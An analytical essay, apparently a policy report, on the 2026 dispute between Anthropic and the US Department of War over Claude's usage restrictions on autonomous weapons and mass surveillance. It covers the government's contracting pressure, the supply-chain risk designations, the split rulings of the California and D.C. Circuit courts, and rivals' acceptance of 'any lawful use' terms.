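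In two large experiments reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence* (2026), Tappin and McKay found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. A party label therefore seems likely to sway voters more on a restriction few have read about than on one whose terms they know. Publishing the exact wording, with an example of what it forbids and what it still permits, would probably help more than asking voters to keep an open mind.

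A label can also damage the company's product. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and ChatGPT tried to change their minds. Some first saw a message that the chatbot was biased against their party. The strongest version added true details about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

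Agreement with the misconception, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one. The message cut persuasion by (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20, or 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. A general warning about bias that mentioned no party had almost no effect. The reduction did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

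The material about Altman resembles what critics said about the politics of Anthropic's executives, staff and donors. But DiGiuseppe and Robison measured whether people trusted a chatbot's arguments. Someone may distrust Claude's views on tax and still want a human to approve every military strike.

### What a proper test would randomise

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a useful model. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary AI rules and asked which they preferred. They randomly varied whether each rule favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rule was national or international. Left-right ideology did not shape people's choices. In policing and warfare, respondents preferred government authority to company authority. This suggests another reason people may oppose a company's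 restriction, which is that they think a company is the wrong body to set the limit, even if they like the limit itself.

To test the party label, researchers would show every respondent an identically worded restriction and randomise the information that accompanies it. Some respondents would read that an unnamed company wrote the restriction, some that Anthropic did and some that Congress did. Separately, some would read that Republican leaders oppose it, some that leaders of both parties support it, and some would read nothing about party. The researchers should also vary whether a Republican or a Democratic administration wants the forbidden use, since people may simply distrust the other party's government with it. They could also tell some respondents that a competitor will supply the use anyway.

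The effect of a Republican attack would then be the party gap among people who read about the attack, minus the gap among people who read nothing about party. If the attack moved each party by 8 points in opposite directions, the gap would grow by 16 points. The two groups would need about 1,200 Democrats and Republicans in total to give an 80% chance of detecting that change. If each party moved by only 4 points, they would need about 4,900, more than any poll on the dispute included.

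Such an experiment would measure how the label affects people who see it, but not how many have already absorbed it. To measure that, pollsters would have to ask which party people associate with Anthropic, and with each restriction, before mentioning any politician, and repeat the question in the same words every few months.

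## What a government buyer can do to a supplier that refuses

Officials who want a usage restriction removed can put pressure on the supplier as its customer, without waiting for public opinion to change. A government can do this in ways that a private customer can't. Its options range from measures that lose the supplier a single sale to ones that can scare off even companies that have never sold anything to the government.

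### Letting the contract run out

A buyer can decline to renew a contract. This breaks no promise, and outsiders may never learn that a restriction was the reason. Short contracts make this easier. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, had a deal that gave agencies Claude for $1 per user. In September, Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that the one-month extension would carry the deal to 31 October. A supplier with so short a contract has to consider the next renewal whenever it refuses a request.

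A threat to drop a supplier works only if the buyer can manage without that supplier. In his memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told program managers to build systems whose components they can replace at commercial speed. Other companies must be able to connect their products without the original contractor's help. There are good reasons for this unrelated to usage restrictions, such as getting better models sooner, but it also weakens a supplier's position in any dispute.

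### The same clause for every supplier

In the same memorandum, Hegseth ordered the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put the "any lawful use" language into contracts. LexBlog noted that the Department did not publish the wording at first. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* traces tension between the Department and AI developers generally over the scope of permitted uses to the last quarter of 2025. A standard clause saves the buyer from arguing with each supplier about each use. A company that objects must then ask for an exception, whereas before it could offer its own terms.

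This order is one an ordinary customer might make, but Hegseth put it in the same paragraph as a partisan rejection of diversity programs and models with ideological "tuning".

The buyer writes some of the rules that determine what the clause permits. Hegseth's memorandum also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, presumably including some of the Department's own policies. In June, Trump told Hegseth to update the Department's autonomous weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, within 90 days and to review it every year. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that modest changes were feasible in that time but a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" agrees in advance to whatever these officials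 decide, within the limits of statute and the Constitution.

GSA tried something similar for civilian agencies. In March it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for all its AI contracts. The main term was an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use the system for any lawful government purpose during the contract (Venable, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, 2026). According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the licence reflected the Anthropic dispute, and the draft would also have stopped a model's guardrails from blocking lawful government work. GSA pulled back from the licence in June, after a first round of public comment (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

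GSA released the final text of the clause at the end of September, effective 19 October. It used a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts and that the government can suspend its use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service. GSA planned to add the clause to its main government-wide purchasing schedule on 6 November.

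The final clause appears to omit the broad licence. If so, other terms would override a usage restriction only where they conflict with it. GSA also requires suppliers to report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. GSA's retreat suggests that suppliers can get a standard clause softened when they object together and in public. But GSA may also have found the licence easy to give up, since most civilian agencies have no use for autonomous weapons.

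### Cancelling, and telling others to cancel

Federal contracts normally let the government terminate "for convenience", which means it pays for work already done but not for the profit the supplier expected. Termination "for default" is harsher and is based on a claim that the supplier failed to perform. It can leave the supplier owing the extra cost of a replacement and hurt its later bids.

On 5 June, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders national security agencies to use either kind of termination, as far as the law allows, against companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company may have the power to block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or to materially change it without the government's approval. The order also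 covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, but must report it personally to two of the President's assistants within 30 days.

A usage restriction may not break this policy, because a contract term gives the supplier no technical power to stop anything, whereas a remote shutdown switch would. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) nonetheless describes the order broadly, as aimed at companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that agencies would still have to write the policy into individual contracts.

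A president can also order every agency to stop buying from a company, as Trump did on 27 February. Such an order extends to agencies that had no objection to the restriction, and it prevents the supplier from replacing the lost sales elsewhere in government. GSA, for example, removed Anthropic from its contract programs. The order does little to give the government the use that the supplier forbids, so it makes more sense as pressure on the supplier to give in or as a warning to other suppliers.

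### Declaring the supplier a risk

The government can treat a disagreement over terms as a security matter by designating the supplier a supply-chain risk. Section 3252 lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as intelligence and weapons networks, to reduce the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert them. FASCSA covers a wider range of information technology, and other agencies can also use it. Under FASCSA, a supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded, but an agency can exclude it first if the agency finds the matter urgent.

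The Department used both laws against Anthropic. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so the company had to bring two cases, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. A judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

Either designation reaches beyond the Department's own purchases. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that nobody doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Reuters' *US issues strict AI guidelines as Anthropic dispute continues* reports that the formal step a week later was narrower, barring contractors from using the company's technology in work for the US military. A contractor could therefore keep using Claude for other customers, but only if it could separate that work from its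 military work. Some would presumably find it cheaper and safer to drop Claude.

### Forcing the supplier to deliver

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Amodei wrote in his statement of 26 February that the Department had threatened to use the Act to remove the two restrictions.

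That would have gone beyond the Act's usual purpose of putting government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The Act's regulations allow a company to reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage terms were among these. The Department could have replied that Anthropic already sold it the model and had agreed to special terms with it before.

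Amodei also pointed out that the Department was threatening both to exclude Claude because it was dangerous and to compel its delivery because it was necessary. The two threats make sense together only as bargaining by a buyer that wanted the model on its own terms and would rather lose it than accept the supplier's.

### The sequence of the dispute

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Department awards Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. |
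| Autumn 2025 | The Department asks Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions. |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language in all AI contracts. |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei, threatens penalties and sets a deadline of 27 February. |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses to give up the last two restrictions. |
| 27 February | Trump calls Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and orders all agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announces a designation. |
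| Early March | The Department makes formal determinations under section 3252 and FASCSA, and gives its units 180 days to remove Claude. |
| 3 June | The Department refuses to reconsider. |
| 5 June | Trump signs NSPM-11. |
| Autumn 2026 | The Department states that it has stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting platform made by Palantir. |

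Until 26 February, the Department used only pressure that a customer of any politics might use, though it threatened worse. The penalties then spread within a day from one set of contracts to the whole government, well beyond what the Department needed to replace Claude.

The six-month removal period also suggests that the Department still needed Claude. Six months would have been a long time to leave it in military systems if it had posed an urgent danger of sabotage. The Department may have judged that removing it immediately, during a war in Iran, was even riskier, in which case it was relying on the supplier it had just declared unsafe.

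### Who should set the limits

The Department's case rests first on democratic authority. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) argues that soldiers answer to a President whom the public elected, and not to a private company. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive as they can a president who misuses military power. Someone who is glad that Anthropic refused might object if a supplier with other politics forbade the use of its software to defend a particular ally. If suppliers may choose which lawful military uses to allow, the armed forces will be bound by the differing foreign policies of private companies.

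The Department's other concern is that an officer can't stop in the middle of an operation to ask whether a vendor would count the task as mass surveillance. Breaking Defense reported that Claude was the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks, and that Anthropic had questioned Claude's reported use in planning an operation against Venezuela. In his February statement, Amodei denied that the company had ever objected to a particular operation.

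Anthropic could not switch off a model already in use, but it could decline to supply the next one. This matters because Hegseth's memorandum requires new models within 30 days of their public release. Tillipman thought the government's underlying problem was dependence on single suppliers.

I would separate these concerns, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

A contract could require the supplier to keep the system running for a fixed period while the parties settle a dispute, and Amodei had offered to help with a smooth transition to another provider. Such a term would protect operations without permitting either of the forbidden uses, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a supplier should have no say in how the government uses its system.

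Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. On weapons, Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary, and said that the Department had not taken up an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. A manufacturer often knows its product's limits better than the customer does, but manufacturers usually handle this by warning customers. The Department could also reply that it tests weapons itself and is entitled to decide how much risk to run. Hegseth says openly in his memorandum that he considers moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

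Amodei argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. AI can assemble the scattered records that the government lawfully buys into a detailed picture of anyone's life, for millions of people at once. The Department's best answer is that Congress should change the law. Until it does, "any lawful use" permits this surveillance. NSPM-11 does not prevent it, because it forbids only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, and Anthropic objected to surveillance that is currently legal.

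The argument about surveillance seems to me the stronger one for a private limit.

The Department can test a weapon, which could in principle settle whether it is reliable, but the public can't find out through testing whether officials are using a legal gap that few people know about.

### The price of refusing

The contract itself was a small part of Anthropic's business. Its ceiling was $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the contract was worth at most about 0.7% of that.

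In court, Anthropic's executives described much larger losses. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, after allowing for how likely customers were to read the designation as broadly as possible. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's average yearly value. Anthropic was seeking an emergency order at the time, which gave it a reason to estimate high. In April it announced that revenue was running above $30 billion a year, so the dispute had evidently not stopped its growth. But a judge had blocked most of the measures in late March, and nobody knows what they would have cost had they stayed in force.

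Investors can also react. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The firm had no use for autonomous weapons or surveillance, so wanting access to them can't directly explain its decision. It may have worried about Anthropic's federal business as well as Anthropic's politics. Anthropic raised $30 billion from other investors that February, so it didn't need the firm's money.

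If a smaller developer earned $150 million a year and $100 million of that came from the Department, losing the contract alone would remove two-thirds of its revenue. The Department would not need a designation or a presidential order to put pressure on it, and the public might never hear of the dispute.

### Whether contracts follow the party in power

Research on federal contracting suggests that party affects contract awards mostly where political appointees are close to the decision. *Partisan Procurement* (Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis, 2021), a study of US government contracts from 2003 to 2015, found greater turnover among the firms receiving contracts after the White House changed parties, but only in the more politicised agencies. Agencies more responsive to politicians also awarded more noncompetitive contracts in battleground states. The study concludes that limiting appointees'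 role in procurement reduces favouritism.

Which party controls Congress may also affect who wins contracts. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) examines the 1994 election, in which Republicans took both houses. Afterwards, companies whose directors had Republican ties won considerably more contract money, while those with Democratic ties lost some.

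Anthropic's case resembles those in the politicised agencies, because two appointees, Hegseth and Michael, dealt with the company themselves. A supplier whose contract depends on a career contracting officer is probably less exposed to political pressure. But these studies measure who gets contracts, not whether a government punishes a supplier for its terms. A change of party also can't explain Anthropic's exclusion, because the same administration had signed the agreement seven months earlier.

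### Exemptions and a partial return

Even the Department's exclusion had exceptions. In June, Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department, was using Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, and that NSPM-11 allowed a waiver for it. This fits a buyer that tolerates a supplier it dislikes when it has no good substitute. The report doesn't show that the NSA accepted Anthropic's two restrictions, and the Department's autumn statement may mean that this exception has ended.

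Senior officials gave little sign of a wider settlement. In early September, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had commented on the company, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

On the civilian side, GSA chose to expand its agreement with Anthropic, even though the President's description of the company applied to GSA's purchases as much as to the Department's. Wilkinson (2026) reported on 27 October, in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, that the new deal gives federal agencies 40% off usage charges for Claude models, with no minimum purchase. Court rulings against the President's order made the deal possible, but they did not oblige GSA to negotiate a discount. The partisan label was evidently not enough to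 keep Claude out of agencies that had no need for the uses Anthropic forbids.

A supplier in a future dispute may find it harder to get help from Congress. On 20 November, Trump ordered all federal contractors to tell the White House and their contracting agencies immediately about congressional requests concerning their work or communications with the executive branch. Crowell & Moring report that contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. An agency could therefore try to keep its correspondence with a supplier about a disputed usage restriction from the legislators who could turn that restriction into law.

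## What the courts protect and what they leave open

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms may buy elsewhere, but in 2026 two federal courts gave Anthropic different answers on whether it may also punish the supplier.

Suppose a city buys lunches from a caterer who won't work on Sundays, and she complains in the local paper that the city is pressuring her to. The city may drop her because it needs Sunday lunches, but not because she complained. The First Amendment bars the government from penalising people for what they say, even by withholding business it could have withheld for another reason. If the city drops her the day after the complaint appears, a judge has to decide which reason was the real one. If the city also tells every restaurant it buys from to stop dealing with her, it goes well beyond choosing its own caterer.

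Anthropic was in a similar position. In a single statement on 26 February, it refused a contract term and publicly explained why. It filed two suits on 9 March. The San Francisco suit challenged the President's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The Washington suit challenged only the exclusion under FASCSA.

### California: punishment for criticism

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked all three measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts only while the case continues. She left the Department free to stop using Claude by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She did so without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

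Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if the company had kept quiet.

Lin found evidence of motive in the government's papers. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Michael wrote on 2 March. He argued that the risk from Anthropic had grown during the negotiations, partly because the company insisted on restrictive terms and partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also announced the penalties on social media before it began the process the law requires. Lin thought this made little sense unless the government wanted to make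 a public example of the company.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm. During that time, the Department's security agency vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top secret work. The government had also written in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. Signing the contract would not have removed that fear, so Lin concluded that the refusal to sign could not explain the penalties.

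The filing is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done on 27 February, because government lawyers wrote it months later. His threat of 24 February applied only if Anthropic refused the term, so the company would probably have avoided what he threatened by signing.

The government also asked for a more lenient test, which courts use when the government acts as an employer or a customer. That test weighs the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its own operations. Lin refused to apply it because an ordinary customer cannot order other companies to boycott a supplier, and she found that Anthropic would win even under that test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer was reluctant to say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional.

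### Continued interest in Claude

The Department kept negotiating with Anthropic after it declared the company a danger. Michael's "very close" email of 4 March is the clearest example. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new Mythos model to defend software against attack. Ten days later, Amodei discussed possible collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

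She accepted that the Department might have quietly made a deal once it had punished the company in public. In her view, this confirmed that the punishment was for the publicity. But the Department could equally have been using the punishment to get better terms, an unusually aggressive way for a buyer to bargain. The continued talks are strong evidence against the sabotage explanation but weaker evidence of retaliation for speech.

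### Why the section 3252 designation failed

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. A supplier that writes its restrictions into a contract discloses them. The Department's own 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups.

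The government's technical case narrowed as the suit went on. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from new versions. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its only remaining argument was that the Department could not trust the company. Lin held that a vendor does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

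She also found that the Department had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only stated that none were available. The Department's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with the company, and conceded that no statute allowed it.

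Anthropic did not win everything. Lin rejected its claim that the President had no constitutional authority at all to issue his order.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Department to change suppliers, which Lin's ruling allows, but it does not explain why the Treasury also had to stop using Claude.

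### Washington: the refused term

Only the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under FASCSA. On 8 April, three of its judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Department's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They agreed to hear the case quickly and held the argument on 19 May. They ruled for the Department by two votes to one on 25 September, after the Department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed.

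The wording of FASCSA is broader than that of section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, so as to disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Department had "ample support" for finding such a risk. In the opinion he wrote for the court, he relied on three facts:

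- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude.
- Those restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once.
- A disagreement over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Department unsure that it would work as needed.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

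None of those facts involves ill will. On this reading, a supplier can "manipulate" the use of its product by making the product refuse a task, whatever the supplier's motive. Anthropic objects to this in its later petition, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary power over all contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

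The statute's text gives the majority some support. Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and a model that refuses an order in combat is equally useless whatever its maker intended. But judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, which here are sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction. If "manipulate" covers every deliberate limit on what a product will do, it could cover a printer designed not to copy banknotes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own statements concern different threats.

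The majority also rejected Anthropic's procedural complaint. The Department had used FASCSA's exception for urgent cases, and the judges thought prompt notice and a subsequent chance to contest the decision were enough. Lin had held that the company was entitled to notice before the penalties began, because the government had shown no urgency.

According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the First Amendment question. Her dissent therefore supports neither side on why the Department acted.

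### Two findings on cause

Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the passage that Reason reproduces, he noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The Department still signed an agreement with it in July 2025, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when the company refused the term. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post because Hegseth also complained about the refusal in it.

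| | Lin (California) | Katsas and Rao (Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | President's order, Hegseth's post, section 3252 designation | FASCSA exclusion |
| Main cause | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of the "all lawful uses" term |
| Amodei's statement of 26 February | Protected speech | Final refusal of a contract term |
| Hostile language from officials | Direct evidence of motive | Rhetoric around a contract dispute |
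| Talks that continued after public criticism | Separate from the decision to punish | Evidence against retaliation |

By February 2026, both the advocacy and the restrictions had existed for years without provoking a penalty, so each court could use that fact against the other's explanation. The Department's demand, the press coverage and the refusal were new. Because Anthropic refused the term and criticised the demand in the same statement, the timing of the penalties can't show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked them.

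The judges also considered different speech. Katsas mostly considered Anthropic's long-standing advocacy on AI safety, while Lin considered its public airing of this dispute. His finding that the advocacy was harmless is therefore compatible with her finding that the publicity was not.

Neither court decided whether the party label mattered. Lin treated the President's post as evidence of hostility, but she found that the government had punished criticism, which could come from a company of any politics. She did not rule on Anthropic's separate claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. Katsas attributed the government's actions to a buyer's insistence on its terms.

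In a memo to employees, which The Information published on 4 March, Amodei attributed the Department's hostility to the company's failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up the restrictions. He was not a neutral observer. The memo also can't have caused the designations, because nothing in the record suggests that the government knew of it when Hegseth made them, the day before it was published.

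### How far the law explains the split

Much of the disagreement arises because the courts reviewed different measures. The refused term easily explains why the Department would stop using Claude, but not an order to agencies with no interest in weapons or a ban on unrelated business between private companies. A judge who reviews all of these measures together will more readily suspect punishment than one who reviews a single exclusion. But the two courts do conflict on one point, because Lin also found retaliation in the section 3252 designation, which Hegseth made on the same day as the FASCSA one and which barred Claude from many of the same systems.

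The judges also assigned the burden of proof differently. Lin made the government prove that it would have acted even without Anthropic's speech. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, and his passage on causation mentions no burden on the government. If both motives were present and nobody could tell which was decisive, the government would lose under Lin's approach and might win under Katsas's. But Katsas saw no connection between the speech and the exclusion, so Lin's test would probably not have changed his answer.

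Because the statutes are worded differently, a court could consistently hold that Anthropic was not "an adversary" under section 3252 but was "any person" under FASCSA. But the reason Hegseth acted is a question of fact that doesn't depend on the wording of either statute.

The courts also weighed similar incidents differently. The refusals that Katsas mentioned presumably include the trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin discounted that trouble because it involved the commercial model and Anthropic had helped to fix it. By the government's account, the dispute over the military operation began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. Lin noted that Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the Department before the penalties that the company had no objection. The Washington majority saw reason for doubt about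 how Claude would perform. Officials have to act on doubts before anything goes wrong, and courts usually defer to them on security. But the government conceded in California that it could not distinguish Anthropic's technology from other AI models, which makes it harder to explain why Anthropic in particular had to be excluded.

The evidence best fits a combination of the two findings. Hegseth had offered to drop the matter in return for a signature, so there would probably have been no penalties without the refusal. The public quarrel probably made the penalties broader and harsher than they would have been after a quiet refusal. If so, Katsas is right about why the Department stopped using Claude, and Lin is right about why the government went so much further.

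### What the next company can expect

Neither ruling requires the government to accept a restriction. A company that wins in California keeps its restriction and its other customers, but it can still lose the government contract.

Lin's reasoning protects a company that explains its refusal in public, and a court can grant relief quickly, as Lin did when she issued an injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. She gave weight to the respectful tone of the company's emails and its offers to help with a transition, so a supplier in a similar dispute would do well to write respectfully and make such offers in writing. However, other judges don't have to follow a district court's decision.

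Officials can also learn from their mistakes. An agency that avoids insults, completes the paperwork and limits the penalty to its own purchases would be much harder to beat in court. Lin distinguished her case from another 2026 case, in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, had rejected a retaliation claim over a presidential order. The hostile remarks in that case appeared in accompanying talking points, not in the order itself.

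The Washington ruling is more dangerous for a company that refuses. It will guide every later challenge under FASCSA, because they all go to the same court. An agency that follows the procedure can now argue that a supplier creates a security risk by refusing a term and building restrictions into its product, even if the supplier is honest about both. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

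This makes it hard to design a restriction that lasts. A trained refusal is harder for a customer to get around than a contract term, but the majority counted built-in restrictions as evidence of risk. A limit that exists only in the contract gives the government less evidence to cite, but it is still vulnerable because the majority also relied on the disagreement over what the contract allowed.

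The ruling is also broad enough that officials could use it to hide partisan motives. AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could apply to many of them, and officials could choose which to exclude. An official who disliked a company's politics could demand a term it was known to oppose, then cite the refusal as the reason to exclude it. To prove the real motive, the company would probably need to find a competitor that had the same restriction and kept its contract.

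CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

Under FASCSA, the head of an agency must still find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The law also covers only procurement, so it could not justify the boycott that Hegseth announced.

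### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings, including Lin's, and that Hegseth had denied the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases in eight years is a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most requests for a full-court rehearing, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with California make this request stronger than most.

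The government appealed Lin's March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension. At both sides' request, the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal until the Washington court ruled. When Lin gave her final decision in August, she refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. Whitford (2026), in *US judge’s forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word*, noted the next day that further appeals were possible, but it is unclear whether the government has appealed the August decision. In any such appeal, the Ninth Circuit would have to consider the question of cause itself, because the Washington court's finding does not bind it.

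## What happens when competitors accept the buyer's terms

Even in the California case, which Anthropic mostly won, the court left the Department free to buy AI elsewhere. That freedom matters little unless another company has a good enough model and will accept the terms Anthropic refused. Until late February 2026, Claude was the only model on the networks where the military does its most sensitive work. By 1 May, the Department had announced agreements with eight other companies to put their technology on those networks.

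### The order in which rivals signed

In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each agreed to build prototypes for the Department for up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes these contracts using more than 400 pages of documents that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The four companies differed over the next step, deployment on classified networks.

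xAI was the first to accept "all lawful use" there. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the agreement on 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei. The Department was also hurrying its talks with Google and OpenAI, although one source described OpenAI as "not close to getting a deal". OpenAI had its deal four days later, on the night of Anthropic's exclusion.

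Google followed in the last week of April. It amended its 2025 contract to let the Department use Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). The Department announced the whole group on 1 May.

News reports that day gave three different totals. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) counted six because it treated Google's already known agreement separately. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) included Google and counted seven. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) counted eight because Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement. The final version of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX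 (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies were still settling the details.

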